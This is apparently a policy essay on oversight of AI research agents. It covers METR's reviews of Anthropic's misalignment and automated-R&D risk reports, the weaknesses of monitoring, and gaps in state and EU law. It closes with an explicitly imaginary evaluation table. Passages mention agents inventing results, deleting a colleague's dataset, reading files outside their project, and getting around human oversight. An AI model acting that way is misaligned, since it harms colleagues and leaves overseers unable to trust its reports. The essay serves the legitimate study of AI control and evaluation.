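According to Zinner, Anthropic's plans for this stage consist mostly of more monitoring and security research. The company intends to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and write progress reports that outsiders will review.

Another planned measure is internal testing that finds more ways around the company's safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on October 6, before it announced that it had met the research threshold. The comparison covered safeguards against biological weapons, so it offers little reassurance about research agents inside the company.

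None of this commits Anthropic to stop. Under its policy since February, it would not halt work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and considers the regular risk reports among the few promises that matter. Outsiders can at least examine the argument in those reports.

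These thresholds use cost only to compare AI with human staff. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both ask whether AI could replace researchers at a similar cost, which is a sensible test of whether a company would replace them. The answer depends on whether the cost of AI includes paying people to check its work.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two companies that publish oversight metrics, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither has set limits that would require it to act. Under the published rules, the time people spend reviewing agents' work could fall by half without either company having to do anything.

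### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public arguments that a company's internal models are safe to use. The February report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR's first review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

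The August report also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

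Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepted the report's conclusion but not all of its argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

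They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. This criticism is serious because the same methods might have produced an equally reassuring report about more dangerous models. A conclusion that depends on models' limited abilities also becomes weaker with every new model. Less than a month after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold.

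Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test the models or monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration, which someone who read only that version could hardly have discovered.

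Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote after reading the later assessment that the company appeared to have crossed it already. The two judgements are about different dates, so they may not conflict.

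Ding and colleagues describe a proposal to grade evaluators' access by what they can do with the model, what information they receive and how much time they have. The researchers who proposed this argue that evaluators with limited access are more likely to miss problems. Readers of an outside review should therefore first check how much access the reviewers had.

### What the laws require

Bodkin and colleagues note that rules triggered by a public release do not cover models that a company uses only internally. This is a large gap for research agents, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Some of the models in the recent security incidents had not been released to the public.

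California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than most laws. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework, which must include how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

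But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that invents results or deletes a colleague's dataset would normally do far less harm than that. A published framework may also contain few real limits. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

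New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own framework, but may have nothing to audit on review hours or the accuracy of agents' reports if the framework doesn't cover them.

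Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when assessing risks. This gives companies a reason to test research ability, but the code sets no minimum standard for the quality of an agent's research or the human time spent checking it.

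The AI Act itself has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Gertler and colleagues cite its requirements for technical documentation and automatic logs, and Bodkin and colleagues cite a requirement that the people overseeing a system can understand its abilities and limits. These rules would be useful for research agents, but the high-risk category mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so an agent that runs machine-learning experiments inside a company would rarely qualify.

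Gertler and colleagues found no enacted law that requires a common record of the scaffold. Voluntary certification doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the standard's auditors check that management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work. A comprehension audit would check staff understanding, but no published safety regime requires such understanding for work to continue.

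### An example of a full evaluation report

The illustrative table below combines the proposals with the measures they leave out. The agent and all its results are imaginary.

In this example, an evaluator ran the agent once on each of 60 research questions. Each run cost $500 in model usage and GPU time, for a total of $30,000. People spent 300 hours on setup, supervision and review, which adds $30,000 at $100 an hour. Experts considered 24 of the resulting studies usable, so the $60,000 total comes to $2,500 per usable study.

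The evaluator found no severe harmful acts in 60 runs. If the monitor caught every such act, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be 4.9%. It caught only 18 of 20 planted violations, which raises the limit to about 5.4%. A company planning 1,000 similar projects a year therefore couldn't rule out an average of 54 severe acts a year. The result might justify giving the agent public data and a small budget, but not access to anything whose loss would seriously harm the company.

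| Line | Imaginary entry | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In at least a quarter of projects, the agent produces a study that an outside expert would build on | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Tasks | 60 questions from unpublished machine-learning papers, one run each | Nobody sets a minimum number |
| Scaffold | Exact versions of the model and software; list of tools; read-only web access; uploads need approval; no changes during runs | Gertler and colleagues |
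| Budget | $500 and three days per run | Kapoor and colleagues for cost; Gertler and colleagues for limits |
| Attempts | Results include all 60 runs; five earlier trial runs do not count | Ding and colleagues |
| Quality | 24 usable studies (40%; 95% interval 29 to 53%), graded by outside experts | Ding and colleagues for independent graders; nobody for the interval |
| Harmful acts | No severe acts (upper limit 5.4%); three minor ones, in which the agent read files outside its project | Nobody asks for a rate; state laws require reports of critical incidents |
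| Live monitoring | A second agent watched every run and caught 18 of 20 planted violations | Kapoor and colleagues for monitoring; nobody requires the catch rate |
| Cost per success | $2,500, including people's time but not the cost of errors that pass review | Kapoor and colleagues for running costs; nobody for the rest |
| Human hours | 60 for setup, 60 for supervision, 180 for review | Nobody requires it; Chan and colleagues propose that companies track review time |
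| Quality of review | Reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted research errors | Nobody requires it |
| Interventions | 14: nine for crashed machines, three for account approvals, two for misread instructions | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Logs | All 60 public, with passwords removed; the agent could not edit them | Kapoor and colleagues and Ding and colleagues for release; Gertler and colleagues for protection |
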